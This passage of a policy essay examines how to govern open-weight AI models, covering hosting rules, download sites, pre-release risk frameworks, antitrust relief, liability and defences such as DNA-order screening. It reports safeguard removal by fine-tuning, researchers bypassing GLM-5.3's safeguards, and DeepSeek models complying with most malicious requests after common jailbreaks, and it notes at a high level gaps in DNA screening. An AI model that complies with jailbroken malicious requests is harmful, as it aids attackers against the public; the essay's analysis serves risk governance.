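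These checks show who owns a customer but don't show what the customer does with the chips. They could stop a Chinese developer that rents through an affiliate in Singapore, but they aren't designed to detect a Brazilian or American criminal who asks Kimi K3 to attack a hospital. A rule against misuse would also need a much lower limit, because twenty chips can hold Kimi K3 and two were enough to fine-tune a small model. Identity checks would then have to cover many universities and start-ups, and criminals could still use stolen accounts or buy a few chips.

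A cloud company has more control over how a model is used when it sells the model's answers than when it rents out chips. If it runs Kimi K3 itself, it can screen requests with classifiers, keep records and suspend customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. A customer who rents chips can run any version of the weights, and the cloud company usually doesn't see the requests. Hosting rules could therefore restore some of the control a developer gives up by publishing its weights, but only over customers who use a hosted version.

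Such rules are most likely to work for the largest models. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, cloud providers and larger companies will probably be the first to offer Kimi K3 at scale. But any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A host that pays for screening may therefore lose business unless its rivals have to do the same. Monitoring would also remove the privacy that led many hospitals and law firms to choose open weights, so those with sensitive data would have to buy more of their own hardware.

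### Sites that distribute weights

Download sites can remove a model, ask users to identify themselves, or offer some models only to approved researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes customer checks and monitoring by these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main controls left after publication. People also find test results, warnings and corrected versions on these sites.

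Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and modified versions make removal much harder. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that when users upload a modified version, the original restrictions on use do not reliably carry over. If a site deleted only the official copy, the modified versions would remain available, but deleting them all would remove thousands of harmless tools. Software can sometimes infer which model another one came from, and a developer can put a hidden mark in the weights, but a skilled user can defeat both methods.

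In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face and promised to keep it open. The deal would give the leading supplier of AI chips control of the best-known site for downloading models. Officials could then enforce a hosting rule against an American company that already has to follow chip rules and has a lot to lose by ignoring them. Nvidia could also afford the reviewers and security staff the hosting rule would require.

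But Nvidia earns money when people buy chips to run open models, and it has campaigned against restrictions on them. If a hosting rule left the site to decide which models were dangerous, Nvidia would be judging releases that help sell its main product. It might also favour models that run best on its own chips. An outside body should decide instead. The rule should also apply to every large host, because otherwise developers and users could move to a smaller site or to ModelScope, a Chinese one that American officials can't easily control.

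### Checks before publication

Tse and colleagues put most of the burden on developers before publication because controls are weak afterward. Their framework, published in November 2026, is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Under the framework, developers should consider the following four things together.

1. The deployment environment, meaning where and under what supervision people will use the model. With open weights, this could be almost anywhere.
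2. The threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, from careless users to well-funded attackers.
3. The enabling capability, meaning what the model could do after a capable attacker had removed its safeguards and trained it further.
4. Societal resilience, meaning how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A capability should therefore count as dangerous sooner in an open model than in a closed one, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can supervise them all. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model openly and should hold back a red one. It should restrict a yellow model or release it in stages, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.

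Z.ai followed the yellow procedure when it gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. This precaution was real but brief, and Anthropic's researchers later bypassed the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. The framework relies on developers' overall judgement of its four factors and sets no numerical threshold for combining them. That may be unavoidable, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

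The framework also recommends lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This saves small developers money, and most such models are harmless. But a model can lag behind the best closed ones and still be the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability, which anyone who downloads it can use without safeguards. Developers should compare a new release with earlier open-weight models as well as with closed models that have working safeguards.

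Developers also need to decide which attackers they are worried about. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that safety tests often leave this vague. He proposes that developers describe an attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. They would write this description before testing so that they can't choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results, much as medical researchers publish their plans before a trial.

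Suppose one company tests whether its model helps a biology student who has $1,000 and a month, and another tests whether its model helps a professional team that has $1 million and a year. Both could report that their model "does not enable a biological attack" and mean very different things. A regulator could see the difference with Zhang's descriptions. The method cannot estimate how many attackers of each kind exist or determine which risks are acceptable, and Zhang leaves the second question to others.

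Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. A test of what an unskilled attacker could do should therefore start with the modified model, not the official one. A biological attack may still be too difficult for someone who has the best modified model, because downloading a file doesn't provide a laboratory, money or years of practical experience.

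Developers can ignore both proposals because they are voluntary. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment under its own safety framework. One company can also publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A cautious developer then takes on the burden of testing and delay, but the capability may spread anyway.

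Tse and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, a chip that would decrypt and run a model only after someone authorised it. This could give a developer control after release, but nobody has demonstrated it for a frontier model. Users would also need continuing permission, so they would lose the independence that makes open weights attractive.

### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

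The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes using antitrust protection to make careful open releases more common. Leading AI companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, those that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

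The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open ones too irregularly to plan around. It also cites government tests from 2025 in which the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. In the same tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was at least as resistant as every DeepSeek model to attackers trying to take control of an AI agent. So a business can get better protection against some attacks without giving up open weights.

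The proposal would mainly help legitimate users. A company that switched from DeepSeek to an equally capable American model might be harder to attack, but a criminal could keep using DeepSeek or remove the American model's safeguards. The public would also gain from more competition among hosts. The AI companies would give up some sales, and the government would have to pay for or supervise the evaluations.

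The institute acknowledges that the acceptable range for these releases is narrow. A model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and its release must not threaten existing companies' intellectual property. A fixed schedule makes this harder, because a company could lose its antitrust protection if it missed a date, and evaluators would feel pressure to approve whatever was ready. The law would need to excuse a company whose model failed the safety evaluation, or let it publish a less capable one instead. It would also have to limit cooperation to security, because competitors meeting to discuss distillation could easily start discussing prices.

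### Liability for misuse

A court could also make someone pay for the harm after an attack. The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who else is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. Lawmakers could hold the original developer responsible, or the person who removed the safeguards, or the company that hosted the model.

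Strict liability would make the developer pay whenever its model contributed to an attack, however careful the developer had been. This would give developers a reason to consider risks that no inspector had thought of. The developer of a closed model could include the risk in its price, but a company that gives its model away has no customers to share the cost with, so it might stop publishing even models that do far more good than harm.

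Liability for negligence would be less severe, because a developer would pay only if it had skipped reasonable precautions, such as testing what its model could do without safeguards. The work of Tse, Zhang and their colleagues could matter even if no law required it, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with what others in the field recommend. But a careful developer would owe nothing to the victims of its mistakes.

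Neither rule works well for the worst disasters. If a company worth $5 billion contributed to $1 trillion in damage, it could pay at most 0.5% of the total. Its owners would lose no more than in a far smaller disaster, so they have too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

Liability is also hard to prove. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves the model's developer no records, and investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code. Even a victim who won a case against a Chinese developer would have trouble collecting damages. Liability is therefore most useful against American hosts and modifiers, whom victims can identify and take to court.

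### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

If a capability will probably be public within months and nobody can withdraw it after that, it makes sense to use those months to strengthen defenses against it. These defenses work no matter which country a model came from, whether its weights were published or stolen, or who modified it. They also protect people from attacks that don't involve AI.

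Project Glasswing is the clearest example of giving defenders early access to a model. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which shows that early access lets them find flaws on a large scale. That number doesn't measure how much safer anyone became, which depends on how many of the flaws were serious and how many users installed the repairs. If repairs for 95% of 10,000 flaws reached every user in time, attackers with a similar model could still look for the other 500.

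Zhang describes a common argument that attackers will benefit more than defenders because an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to protect every possible way in. He cites early polling in which experts tended to think that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders also can't trust an unreliable AI tool to change a hospital's systems, while an attacker can try again when a tool fails.

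That argument is weaker once an attacker is inside a network, because the attacker then has to complete many steps without anyone noticing. AISI's simulated attack on a small company had 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of catching the attacker at each step, about 19% of attacks would succeed, and at 10% per step, about 3% would. Defenders can improve their chances of detection by using AI to watch for unusual activity, and they don't have to find every flaw first. A small clinic with no security staff benefits little unless its software supplier provides this monitoring.

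Biological defence can also target a step outside the model. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and check the customer's identity. Tse and colleagues give mandatory checks of this kind as an example of resilience. Someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from an open-weight model would still have to get the DNA. The checks add expense for DNA companies and lead to delays and higher prices for legitimate laboratories.

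Screening DNA orders has gaps, however. An attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening works best if every supplier has to do it. An attacker could also split an order among several companies or make short pieces of DNA with a laboratory machine. A capable model might suggest altered sequences that a simple comparison would miss. Screening also doesn't stop anyone from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one.

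The main objection to relying on defence is that much of it may arrive too late, because vaccines, better ventilation and replacements for old hospital machines take years and a lot of public money. Developers and their customers get much of the benefit of a release, while much of the preparation falls to hospitals, software volunteers and taxpayers. Governments could charge the largest developers for some of this preparation, though the money would be hard to collect from foreign companies that give their models away.

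Some countries will also be better prepared than others. Tse and colleagues say that a release may be acceptable only in societies that can absorb the harm. But a developer that publishes weights can't limit them to the countries that are ready, so it must either wait for the least prepared or accept a risk on their behalf.
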